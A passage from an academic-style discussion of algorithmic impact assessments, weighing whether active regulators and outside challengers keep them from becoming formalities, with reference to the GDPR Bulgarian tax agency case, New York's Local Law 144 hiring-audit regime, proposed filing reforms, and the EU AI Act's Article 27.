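- In what Kaminski calls the UK version, regulators direct their staff and enforcement to wherever the risks are greatest.
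- In enterprise risk management, which the NIST framework for AI represents, organisations use standards to manage their own risks.

The charge of managerialism is most convincing against the last of these and less so against the democratic version, which lets outsiders use an assessment to contest a decision.

This also underlies the usual reply that active regulators and outside participants can stop an assessment from becoming a formality. Mulligan and Bamberger's principles for governance-by-design also support this reply. A company will write a different assessment if it expects an informed official to question the assessment and the people affected to read it.

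The evidence from Bulgaria and New York broadly supports the reply. The GDPR's requirement of "appropriate" measures is at least as vague as anything in Local Law 144. But VB could go to court herself, the tax agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and the judges had to examine what it had done. New York's applicants could not sue under Local Law 144, and the city's regulator mostly waited for complaints. The comparison is far from perfect, since a stolen database that appears online is much easier to notice than a biased shortlist. Lawsuits are also slow. More than four years passed between the attack and the Court of Justice's judgment.

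New York could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and a false statement would give the department something specific to investigate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a related reform, in which employers would send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Neither change would improve a poor audit, but researchers could then calculate a compliance rate.

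Supporters of this reply should also admit that an active regulator needs expensive staff who can tell when an audit measures the wrong cut-off. A regulator may lose interest or funding, and outsiders may not notice for years unless another public body examines its work, as the Comptroller did in New York.

The reply also doesn't fully answer Kaminski's first objection. An official who reads the benefits agency's assessment carefully may still have no power to stop the agency from using the score. The AI Act's bans give regulators that power for a short list of practices, and the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives it to the city council for surveillance technology. For most other uses, including fraud scores, Article 27 of the AI Act will require the agency to describe the harm and how it plans to address it, and then allow the agency to proceed.
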